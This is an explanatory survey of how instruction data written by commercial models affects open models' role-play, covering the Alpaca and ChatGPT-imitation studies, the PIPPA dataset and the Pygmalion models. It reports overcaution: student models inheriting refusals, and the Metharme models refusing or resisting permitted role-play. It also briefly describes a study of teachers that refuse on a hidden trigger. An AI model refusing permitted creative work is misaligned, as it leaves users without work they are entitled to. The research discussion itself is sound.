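# Instruction data from commercial AI models and its effect on role-play

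## Instruction data, role-play and the question between them

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with answers, which developers use to teach a language model to respond to users. People can write the answers, but since 2023 commercial models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have written a large share of them, and the makers of open models (whose weights anyone can download) have trained on those answers.

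Role-play is an awkward use for a model trained on instruction data from commercial models. A person gives the model a character, perhaps a pirate captain or a jealous sister, and the two write a scene together, turn by turn. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), which introduced a dataset of role-players' chat logs, warned that instruction data from OpenAI's models might not suit role-players and might limit a model during role-play. Whether the warning was right depends first on what a model learns from another model's answers.

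### From base model to assistant

A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with what reads like scraps of a web page, mentioning the governor of Florida, a deadline about internet gambling and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

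Supervised fine-tuning is the first of those later stages. The developer shows the model requests with their answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where x is the request, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the model's weights. Each term measures how unlikely the model found the next token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss. One to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

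Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, as Lambert points out, but developers mask the request so that the model learns to answer users rather than predict them. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) includes the mask in its loss formula as a factor of 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for the rest. In conversations with many turns, developers can train the model on every turn the assistant wrote or only on the last. The fine-tuned models in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a paper on dialogue with personas, learn from the last turn alone, with the biographies and earlier dialogue serving only as context. A model trained this way practices replying with a character description in its context but doesn't practice writing such descriptions.

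The formula rewards a high probability on the exact words that somebody wrote, and it has no term for whether an answer is true, well written or in character.

When that somebody is another model, developers call the practice distillation. The model that writes the text is the teacher and the model that trains on it is the student. In the original, stricter version the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training on the teacher's finished answers is a cheaper approximation that pushes the student in the same direction. Write q for the teacher's distribution over answers and p for the student's. Averaged over many answers, the loss is then

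$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's answers, depends only on the teacher, so training the student doesn't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So the student with the lowest possible loss gives the same answers as the teacher, with the same probabilities, on the requests in the dataset. If the teacher opens a third of its replies to worried users with a line of sympathy, so does that student.

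Real students fall short of this because they see a limited number of examples and are often much smaller than their teachers. The formula also doesn't determine what a student will do with requests unlike the ones it trained on. This matters a lot for role-play, because a role-play prompt looks very little like "Give three tips for staying healthy", a typical entry in the dataset that made this kind of training popular.

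### How Stanford made the Alpaca data

That dataset is Stanford Alpaca, from March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 seed tasks, which are requests and answers written by people. They put seed tasks into a prompt as examples and had an OpenAI model write similar requests and answer them. This produced 52,000 distinct requests with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's on everyday requests such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and the OpenAI model's in 89. This result explains the excitement, though the test was small, as the researchers acknowledged.

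The method came from *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which a plain pretrained model, with no outside teacher, generates tasks and answers and then trains on those that pass a filter. The Stanford team's notes on their code, *Stanford Alpaca*, list their changes to the pipeline. They generated 20 requests at once to save money, kept one example per request, and used text-davinci-003 instead of davinci. The last change turned self-training into distillation, because text-davinci-003 was a commercial model that already followed instructions. The team also wrote a new prompt that explicitly limited requests to one or two sentences and answers to fewer than 100 words.

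The answers in Alpaca's training data came from text-davinci-003, but later papers, including Gosling and Dale's, often credit ChatGPT. Taori and colleagues name text-davinci-003 throughout and list ChatGPT separately. They also observe that Alpaca's own answers are typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attribute this to the shorter outputs of text-davinci-003. The two models are easy to confuse because both came from OpenAI within the same few months. But understanding what a student model inherits requires knowing the provenance of its data, meaning which person or model wrote the text and for what purpose.

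Other developers did use ChatGPT soon afterwards. Evol-Instruct, for instance, used it to rewrite Alpaca's requests into harder ones and answer them, which produced 250,000 pairs, according to *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, a newsletter survey of the datasets of 2023. Lambert judges that model-written answers have since largely replaced human ones in instruction data. He estimates that dataset size has grown from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training models to reason.

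### What role-players ask of a model

A role-player starts from a character profile, a written description of who the character is and how they behave, often with a few sample conversations. In the logs that Gosling and Dale collected from Character.AI, a website for chatting with invented characters, every conversation opens with a greeting in which the character sets the scene and hands the turn to the user. The conversation may then last a few turns or several thousand. Both sides mix speech with narrated action, and both can change the story. Alpaca's examples, by contrast, are single exchanges with no character and no conversation history.

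The characters can also be unpleasant. A scene may call for a rude innkeeper, a frightened recruit or a torturer, and it is ruined if the torturer keeps showing concern for the user's comfort.

Role-play is a common use of open models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 300 models. They attributed about 52% of the tokens that open models processed there to role-play and 15–20% to programming, the second-largest use.

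The figure is a rough estimate. The researchers never saw the conversations. They relied on an automatic classifier from Google, which labelled about 0.25% of prompts from at most their first 1,000 characters, and the labels go back only to May 2025. Their role-play category is also broad. Nearly 60% of it falls under role-playing games, 15.4% under adult content, and a similar share under resources for writers. The figure counts tokens rather than people, and long chats raise the count because each new message usually resends the earlier turns to the model. It also doesn't hold for language models in general. Across all models on OpenRouter, open and closed, programming had passed half of the traffic by late 2025, and role-play was a very small share of Claude's use. Even so, if training on assistants' answers does make open models worse at playing characters, many of their users could notice.

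### One line, two answers

In an invented example, a character profile describes Maren, who keeps a toll bridge in the mountains. She is hard and deep in debt, and soldiers once burned her village. The user plays a fugitive and writes, "I've no money. Please, let me cross before the soldiers come."

An assistant might answer: "I'm so sorry you're in this situation! Being without money when you feel unsafe can be overwhelming. Here are some options: 1. Explain your circumstances calmly to the toll-keeper. 2. Offer to pay at a later date. 3. Look for another route. Stay safe, and let me know if I can help with anything else!"

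An answer in character might read: "Maren's hand stops on the chain. She looks past you, down the road. 'Soldiers,' she says. 'And you led them here.' She doesn't lift the bar. 'Those boots would fetch eight marks. Take them off.'"

The request is identical in both cases, so the only difference is which words training makes more likely. Training on the assistant's answer raises the probability of sympathy after a plea for help, then a numbered list, then an offer of more help. It also teaches the student to predict the answer without using the profile, because nothing in the answer depends on Maren's debts or history. In the second answer, the pause at the word "soldiers" and the price of the boots are hard to predict without the profile. Using the profile lowers the loss, so training pushes the student towards character fidelity, which is how closely its words and actions match the character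 it was given.

When Maren turns down the fugitive, the model is still carrying on with the scene the user asked for, so this isn't a refusal in the sense meant here. In a refusal, the model would drop the character to decline the request, with something like "I can't continue a story in which someone exploits a person in danger".

### Three possible limits

The first way a commercial teacher might limit its student is through refusals. Companies give their models safety training to make them avoid harmful outputs, so the teacher declines some requests. If those refusals stay in the dataset, the student is trained to reproduce them like any other answer. A student with no safety training of its own could learn the wording of refusals, and perhaps when to use them, and then break character when a story turns violent.

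A student model may also pick up its teacher's style, including its usual response length, frequent use of lists and stock phrases. Stock phrases here are wordings that a model repeats far more often than human writers do.

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up their style, and Alpaca's short answers are an early example. In 2023 experiments, models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style more readily than its accuracy. A habit that goes unnoticed in a single answer can become hard to bear when it recurs over forty turns of role-play.

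The remaining worry is that the student model will play a narrow range of characters. Commercial chat models learn to present an assistant persona, a helpful and polite default character. A student trained on thousands of answers in that voice may make every other character more like the assistant, so that a villain relents or an innkeeper apologises. Lambert describes related work by Lu and colleagues, who recorded the internal activity of models playing more than 275 roles. They found that the largest difference between roles was how closely each resembled the default assistant. In Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, engineers and analysts were close to the assistant, while tricksters, bards and prophets were furthest from it. This shows that roles in some models vary in this way, but not that training on an assistant's answers moves a student's characters closer to the assistant.

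There is a decent reason to expect less damage than this suggests. Base models are trained on a great many stories, and a modest amount of fine-tuning may leave that knowledge intact, so that a good character profile can still elicit it. Lambert holds a similar view, that later training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining, though he expects this to be true only when the later training is light. If he is right, a model fine-tuned on a small dataset of assistant answers would be less likely to play a convincing torturer by default, but it could still do so.

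### Four things behind one label

The description "generated by a commercial model" covers at least four separate properties of a dataset, any of which could produce the limits above.

One difference between instruction datasets is who wrote the text. *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 examples in English and Chinese. LLaMA models trained on these examples did better on new tasks than models trained on data from earlier teacher models. This result concerns general tasks, not role-play, but it shows that the choice of OpenAI model can affect how well the trained model performs.

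What the writer was asked for may matter as much. Alpaca's prompt called for brief answers to brief requests, and neither a person nor a model would have produced Maren under those instructions. Employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote 15,000 examples by hand, but most of the categories were tasks such as summarising and answering questions. In the chats that Gosling and Dale collected, by contrast, a commercial model wrote the characters' side as role-play.

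Most dataset makers used simple rules or another model to discard bad examples, according to *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, while the volunteers behind the OpenAssistant dataset rated quality by hand. A rule that deletes every answer containing "as an AI" would remove many refusals but would not change the style of the remaining answers. A filter against offensive language might delete villains' dialogue, whether a person or a model wrote it.

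Finally, the model the developer starts from matters. Stronger base models make stronger students, and some students start from a model that is already an assistant. Lambert describes how researchers trained several versions of one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different personality. When asked where to buy steroids, every version refused, as the original model had, though the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

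## The 2023 experiments in imitating ChatGPT

By the spring of 2023, many developers believed that a small open model could come close to ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. Alpaca had encouraged this belief. The Vicuna Team (2023) then spent around $300 fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored the resulting model, Vicuna, and ChatGPT on 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" but put the figure, rounded to 90%, in their headline.

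Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley were nearly as hopeful. In *Koala*, they reported that people rated their model at least as good as ChatGPT on more than half of the test requests. They also noticed that the model stated falsehoods with great confidence, and wondered whether small models learn a large model's confident style before its accuracy.

In May, the same researchers and one new co-author tested that guess in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023), the first careful measurement of what a model learns from training on a commercial model's outputs.

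### The students and their data

The researchers trained three student models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and two versions of LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The student models learned only from ChatGPT's finished answers.

Most of those answers came from ShareGPT. The researchers began with about 90,000 conversations and kept roughly 50,000 after removing duplicates and those that weren't in English. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a collection that pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They called the mixture ShareGPT-Mix. Across the experiments, the training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

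Very little of the ShareGPT data was role-play. When the researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT requests by hand, 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% asked general questions and 16% asked for code. Only 6%, or three requests, counted as chat. One conversation they reprint comes close to role-play. In it, a user inventing an elven capital named Oniver tells ChatGPT to ask questions about the city. ChatGPT opens its replies with "I understand" and then asks about the city's founding or economy, but in the turns shown it never speaks as a resident.

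In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve instruction datasets and noted that ShareGPT included requests for educational role-play and fan fiction. In their copy of ShareGPT, the average conversation had 3.2 rounds and the average answer had 358 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca. Training on ShareGPT therefore gives a model practice in writing long answers in short conversations.

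Gudibande and colleagues hired about 70 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests from outside the training data. The workers didn't know which model had written which answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more ChatGPT text soon stopped improving these ratings, but starting from a larger base model kept improving them.

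### How closely the students copied ChatGPT's style

The researchers then measured the style of the answers that had impressed the crowd workers.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 80M | After 150M | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
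| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The last column shows how often ChatGPT matches itself, which sets a ceiling for the students. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so it answers the same request differently each time. The researchers compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, just as they had compared the students' answers. When the first answer contained a list, the second did too only 83% of the time. A student that writes a list in 81% of these cases has closed 68 of the 70 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. On summary paragraphs, it closed 46 of 53 points.

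The researchers call this a rough upper bound. A student that put a list in every answer would score 100% in the top row, so that row can't show whether a student learned when ChatGPT writes lists or learned to write them everywhere. Answer length is more informative. Before training, the length of LLaMA's answers was almost uncorrelated with the length of ChatGPT's. Afterwards the correlation was 0.62, so the student tended to write long answers to the same requests as ChatGPT did, which means it had learned something about when to use the style as well as the style itself.

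Models need little data to learn ChatGPT's tone, and their imitation of it stopped improving within 20 million tokens. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the Vicuna developers' follow-up, reports a large gain from even less data. Training LLaMA 7B on 3,000 selected conversations raised the score GPT-4 gave it from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while training on the whole collection, about 77 times as many tokens, raised it only to 6.00. Longer answers may explain some of that gain, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to prefer answers with more distinct tokens.

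The style can also hide bad answers. Gudibande and colleagues print two replies to a question about how one machine-learning method improves on another. Both open with an overview, continue with a list and end with a summary. ChatGPT's reply is mostly correct, but the student's is wrong throughout.

### Toxicity and refusals

The students also picked up some of the effects of ChatGPT's safety training. The researchers gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a passage with abuse, and rated the continuations with an automatic toxicity scorer. Students trained on more ChatGPT text produced less toxic continuations. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the student "learns to abstain in a similar fashion to ChatGPT".

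The toxicity scores are much weaker evidence than the style table. As von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cannot or Should Not?*, the test consists of sentences to continue and contains no requests to an assistant. Gudibande and colleagues don't report how often the models refused, so a student's score could have improved because it declined to continue or because it continued politely. The distinction matters little to a role-player, because a scene suffers whether the villain falls silent or turns courteous. The changes were also modest. In the version published a year later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the whole vertical axis of the toxicity plot runs from 0.84 to 0.92.

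A better reason to expect refusals to transfer is their form in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals open with a recognisable refusal phrase and then give a reason. A fixed opening is among the easiest things for a student model to learn under the loss described earlier, because the same few tokens follow many different requests. It also makes these refusals easy to find and delete.

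A filter that looks only for moral objections would miss some refusals, though. Von Recum and colleagues collected more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets and divided them into those where the model should not comply and those where it cannot, for instance because it can't produce images or lacks recent information. "I can't see pictures" is an honest and useful answer from an assistant, but it ends the scene if the model is playing a ship's captain whom the user has just handed a map.

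How often a refusal appears also seems to matter. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time a request contained a hidden trigger. Students trained on their text inherited little of this habit, and transfer depended partly on exposure to the trigger. So the refusals a student is likely to copy are the ordinary ones, scattered through thousands of everyday requests. *Imprinting* (2026), however, looks for teacher traits that pass through data with no refusals in it.

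### Broad and targeted imitation

On tests of knowledge and skill, however, the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than the base models, and sometimes did worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text was added. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), programming problems and Natural Questions (factual questions about things with Wikipedia entries).

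To test whether imitation had failed in general or only when a model imitated everything at once, the researchers made a small dataset for one task. Starting from ten trivia questions with very short answers, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 more of the same kind. They call training on such data local imitation and training on ShareGPT-Mix broad imitation. The 2024 version added a similar comparison for summarising news, using ChatGPT's summaries of other passages as the targeted data.

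| Training data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | News summaries, 7B | News summaries, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base LLaMA) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Targeted | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, training on broad data lowered the 7B model's score by seven points, while training on targeted data raised it by five. Gudibande and colleagues argue, much as Lambert would, that this is because fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Even 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers is less than a six-thousandth of the text LLaMA 13B had already trained on, which was about a trillion tokens.

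The test's format may explain part of the result. The test requires an answer of one or two words and gives credit only for an exact match. The 6,000 trivia answers train the student to answer this way, whereas ShareGPT trains it to write several hundred tokens. The student may therefore have lost some of the seven points on facts it still had but failed to state in the required form. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training data and tests of this kind.

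The results for news summaries, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a reference summary, fit the argument less well. Broad data raised the 7B model's score by 6.6 points, nearly as much as the 7.1 from targeted data. Yet the 2024 text states that broad imitation improved accuracy on none of the benchmarks. Other groups' results also count against that claim. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT, its MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 49.3 and its score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0. In the Vicuna developers' tests, the MMLU score rose from 47.0 to 52.1. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the teams used different copies of the data and different training settings. But broad imitation, which brought the students very close to ChatGPT's style, closed only a small part of the gap in knowledge, since even 52.1 is far below the 70.0 that GPT-3.5, the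 model behind ChatGPT, scored on MMLU.

Training on data for a specific skill doesn't always work better than training on general data. Wang and colleagues found that training on worked reasoning written by people raised the school mathematics score to 40.0, well above the score with ShareGPT. In programming, though, LLaMA 13B scored 34.2 after training on a dataset of coding tasks from text-davinci-003, about the same as with ShareGPT (34.1) and lower than with a general dataset of answers from GPT-4 (36.6). General data from a better teacher model can make up for the lack of a specialised dataset.

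### What this predicts for role-play

Gudibande and colleagues did not test role-play. The straightforward inference from their results is that general assistant data will teach a model ChatGPT's manner and refusals but little skill at playing characters, and that data requested for role-play may do better.

A model fine-tuned on ShareGPT-Mix and asked to play Maren, the toll-keeper with debts and a burned village, would probably give fluent, confident replies of a few hundred tokens, perhaps with a closing paragraph that sums up the scene. Almost nothing in its fine-tuning rewarded it for using a character's profile, so any skill at that would have to come from pretraining. Fine-tuning on several thousand scenes written to character profiles might then help with role-play as 6,000 trivia questions helped with Natural Questions, by giving the model practice in using what it learned in pretraining.

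This inference is weakest where it separates style from skill. The two are easy to separate in trivia, because a wrong date is wrong however confidently the model states it. In role-play, much of the skill is style, including how a character like Maren talks, what she leaves out, and how long she waits before answering. If imitation is good at passing on style, it could work unusually well for role-play, provided the style in the data belongs to characters and not to an assistant.

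*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* provides a rough check on this. It compares models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including role-play. LLaMA 13B won 15.1% of its role-play comparisons with other models, Vicuna 13B won 39.2% and GPT-3.5 won 60.6%. Training on ShareGPT therefore closed about half of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 in role-play, compared with about 86% in the humanities and about 19% in mathematics.

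Vicuna's result is better than "little skill" would suggest, but MT-Bench is a very forgiving test of role-play. Its eighty questions cover eight categories, so only about ten test role-play, and each lasts two turns. That is too short to show whether Maren is still hard-hearted after forty turns. Base LLaMA also often fails to follow instructions, so Vicuna could gain a lot just by attempting the role. The result does make it unlikely that general assistant data leaves a model worse at role-play than its base model. A comparison with a student trained on role-play data instead would be more useful, but MT-Bench doesn't include one.

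Gudibande and colleagues note that the teacher model's abilities roughly cap the student's, which also limits what targeted data can achieve. If a commercial model writes timid villains, a model trained on them will write timid villains too, however carefully the developer words the requests.

### What has changed since 2023

LLaMA's developers had not distilled it from a chat assistant, so any resemblance to ChatGPT after fine-tuning almost certainly came from the fine-tuning. That conclusion is harder to draw now because many current base models have already learned from other models. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), Google trained Gemma 3 with the help of a larger, unnamed model both during and after pretraining, and Microsoft's Phi-4 models rely heavily on model-written text. A developer who fine-tunes one of these models on human role-play may find that it has assistant habits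 that were not in the role-play data.

Developers have also tried imitation on the scale that Gudibande and colleagues thought would be necessary and perhaps not feasible. *It's All Training* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on a trillion tokens of model-written study material based on Wikipedia, over 6,000 times the largest dataset in the ChatGPT experiments. The trained model beat much larger models at answering factual questions from memory, so model-written text can pass on knowledge if there is enough of it. Role-play datasets are far smaller, which makes their conditions closer to those of the 2023 experiments.

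Targeted imitation has also had a large success. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 to write about 800,000 worked solutions, then fine-tuned smaller open models on them without any other training method. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with their base models and found that the distilled models used more logical connectives and more human-sounding phrases, and more often tried several approaches to a problem. These models gained the style and the skill together, because the style was part of how they solved problems. This gives some support to the hope that a model taught a character's style well will also pick up some of the character.

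General-purpose models now depend less on copied answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, a 2026 post, Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning dataset contains around a million requests, and describes training on it as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning contributes more and more. In reinforcement learning, a model tries its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that the teacher model's text gets the student model started and the large gains come later. The teacher's persona can still persist through this later training. Lambert attributes some Chinese models' tendency to introduce themselves as Claude to the early training on Claude's text.

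The Zyphra developer is referring to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A role-play scene at a toll bridge has no answer to check. Role-play models may therefore depend on the text they imitate for longer than mathematical models do, and who writes that text, and for what purpose, probably still matters more for them.

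## PIPPA: chat logs donated by role-players

In December 2022, five months before Gudibande and colleagues published their experiments, a group of role-play enthusiasts called PygmalionAI began collecting the kind of text those experiments left out. The group was building the Pygmalion models, open models made for playing characters, and good dialogue to train them on was scarce. But its members had plenty of role-play saved on Character.AI. In August 2023 Gosling and Dale, the group's lead developers, published the collection as PIPPA, short for Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI. (Dale later worked on Magnum, a series of models trained on Claude's writing.)

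### How users donated their chats

A volunteer known as 0x000011b wrote a userscript, a small program that runs in the browser, to copy a user's chats and the characters' descriptions from Character.AI. Users then uploaded the files to PygmalionAI's server. Character.AI has since changed its website, and the script no longer works.

Gosling and Dale write that users could opt out of the public release and that PIPPA contains only logs whose users explicitly agreed to publication. These standards differ, because a user who overlooks an opt-out has not explicitly agreed. The opt-out covered only publication, so the group could still train its models on unpublished logs.

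AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, described a stricter procedure for publishing its own players' sessions. It would ask only players who had already agreed to share data for improving the AI. Those players would have to opt in a second time, and they could change their answer at any time.

### What a record holds

PIPPA contains 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, and 1,049,015 messages in all. The median conversation length is 10 messages, the mean is 40, and the longest is 11,491. The shorter half of the conversations contains at most about 130,000 messages, an eighth of the total, so a model trained on the whole collection would learn mostly from long chats.

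Pygmalion 2, a later model trained partly on PIPPA, could process at most 4,096 tokens at a time. A chat of several thousand messages has to be split up to fit, and most of the pieces start in the middle of the story.

Each record contains a conversation and the character's name, profile and greeting. A label on every message shows whether a human wrote it. Character.AI didn't provide the dates of the chats, so the record gives only the date of submission, and readers can't tell which version of the service's model generated a given line.

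In the record that Gosling and Dale print, the "character" is the narrator of a survival game set in a frozen world. The greeting leaves the user hungry in the snow with a backpack and a knife, near a camp with smoke rising from it. When the user creeps towards the campfire, the narrator describes two men and a woman lying there, cold and weak. The narrator then offers a choice and lists what the user is carrying, which is a knife, a small bottle of water and two cans of soda. The knife comes from the greeting, so a model can predict it only by using the earlier text. The water and soda are new, and later turns will have to stay consistent with them. Alpaca's examples are single exchanges, so they give a model no practice at using earlier turns or keeping track of new details.

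### The warning and the case for it

In a single sentence at the end of their review of earlier datasets, Gosling and Dale warn that instruction data from OpenAI's models may not suit what role-players want, and that it could also "exhibit limitations during role-play".

The PIPPA paper doesn't specify the limitations, cite evidence for them or test for them. It describes a dataset and reports no results from any model, whether trained on PIPPA or on instruction data. But its comments on other datasets do supply an argument.

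| Dataset | What it contains | What Gosling and Dale find lacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIGHT and MultiLIGHT | Crowd workers' role-play in a fantasy text adventure | Variety of characters and worlds |
| FIREBALL | About 25,000 sessions of Dungeons & Dragons | Variety of characters and worlds |
| DailyDialog | Conversations about everyday topics | Any character or background for the speakers |
| Cornell Movie Dialogs | Dialogue from 617 films | The pictures that the dialogue relies on, and longer exchanges |
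| Reddit and OpenSubtitles collection | Hundreds of millions of turns | Sustained role-play with defined characters |

By these standards, good role-play data has defined characters, long exchanges, many settings and text that makes sense without pictures. Alpaca lacks defined characters and long exchanges. Evol-Instruct makes the requests harder but still doesn't give the model a character to play.

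The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the purpose of the text rather than who wrote it. Gosling and Dale find the dialogue in every row of the table unsuitable, even though people wrote all of it. Their argument also doesn't count against role-play that an OpenAI model writes on request. They acknowledge that some instruction datasets present role-play as an instruction to follow, but they don't explain why that would be inadequate. They don't mention refusals or stock phrases.

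### Who wrote the characters' lines

Gosling and Dale call PIPPA "partially synthetic" because people wrote only one side of each conversation. Character.AI's model, also a commercial product, wrote the other side, apart from the greeting. Willison (2024) quotes the company as saying that it had to pre-train its own models and then post-train them for its service. PIPPA therefore offers a contrast between a commercial model built to be an assistant and one built to play characters, not between human and machine text.

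If the developer masks the users' turns, a model trained on PIPPA learns to predict only the lines that Character.AI's model wrote. PygmalionAI did not mask the users' turns for Pygmalion 2, so that model learned to predict them as well.

Character.AI lets users discard a reply and ask for a new one. The printed record has only one reply per turn, presumably the one the user kept. If so, role-players had already filtered the chatbot's replies by taste before donating the logs.

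Gosling and Dale noticed that the characters' messages tend to be longer than the users', and guessed that Character.AI had trained its model on good role-play writing, but they could not check this. More recently, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions designed to draw out harmful answers to characters on 16 services, including Character.AI. An automatic judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe on average, compared with 17.7% for general-purpose models. The questions were asked directly rather than within role-play scenes, and the services of 2026 may have little in common with the model behind PIPPA. Still, a model trained on the output of models like these is likely to learn far fewer refusals than one trained on an assistant's output.

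Character.AI had restrictions of its own. On December 12, 2022, the month PygmalionAI began collecting chat logs, a user launched the petition *Stop censoring ai-chats, give us premium version* (2022), offering to pay for characters without "harsh censorship". 404 Media later quoted a user who found the filter frustrating because "not every story is sparkles and fun". PIPPA probably preserves some of whatever effect the filter had on villains in the donated chats.

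### What donated logs cost

Nobody checked all the logs, and Gosling and Dale admit that the quality may vary and that some logs may contain unsuitable material. They scanned the public portion for personal information and removed or altered what they found, but warn that some may remain.

Removing names and addresses also leaves sensitive material in the logs. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of 5,000 conversations between people and chatbots, found that the usual categories of personal information miss sensitive subjects such as erotic writing and talk about favourite shows and books, which can reveal sexual preferences. Such subjects may make up most of a role-play log. A user who agreed to publication because the log would be anonymous could still be identified by someone who recognised the story.

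The characters also reflect the tastes of one community. Anime, fantasy and action are the most common categories, and Gosling and Dale attribute this to the many anime fans in PygmalionAI and its members' interest in role-play. PIPPA contains only a small fraction of the characters on Character.AI, the site its chats came from. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) gathered more than 3 million characters, over two thousand times as many as PIPPA has, and still didn't include every public one. A model trained on PIPPA could avoid the assistant persona but still play a narrow range of characters, such as anime heroes.

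### How the Pygmalion models behaved

The early Pygmalion models came out before the paper, and their makers' notes are the main record of what training on such logs does. PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 1.3B*, the notes published with a small early model, reports that the model can get stuck repeating phrases or whole sentences. The group believed it had learned this from its training data, 56 megabytes of partly machine-written dialogue. So role-play data can pass on verbal habits too, although a model this small might repeat itself whatever it trained on.

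The larger model, described in PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B*, started from GPT-J, an open base model, and was also trained on 56 megabytes of dialogue. PygmalionAI warned that it would produce X-rated text in some circumstances, and hadn't yet tested it enough to list its faults. The group later reported that the community thought it had the most "soul" of its models.

Two models that PygmalionAI built on LLaMA 7B are the closest thing to a test of the warning. According to the group's notes, reposted in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *pygmalion-7b* and *metharme-7b*, it trained Pygmalion 7B on part of the 6B model's data, and Metharme 7B on role-play, stories and conversations mixed with ordinary instruction data. The group gave neither model any safety training. Yet in PygmalionAI's *Introducing Pygmalion 2*, posted about a month after the PIPPA paper, the developers complained that the Metharme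 models were "soulless" and were often reluctant to role-play in certain scenarios, or refused outright. They blamed badly cleaned training data.

This supports the warning, at least on refusals. Since there was no safety training to explain the refusals, they most likely came from the data, and instruction data is the obvious source. But the developers published no count of refusals and didn't say which datasets contained them. Their diagnosis also suggests that better filtering might have been enough, which would be easier than avoiding commercial models.

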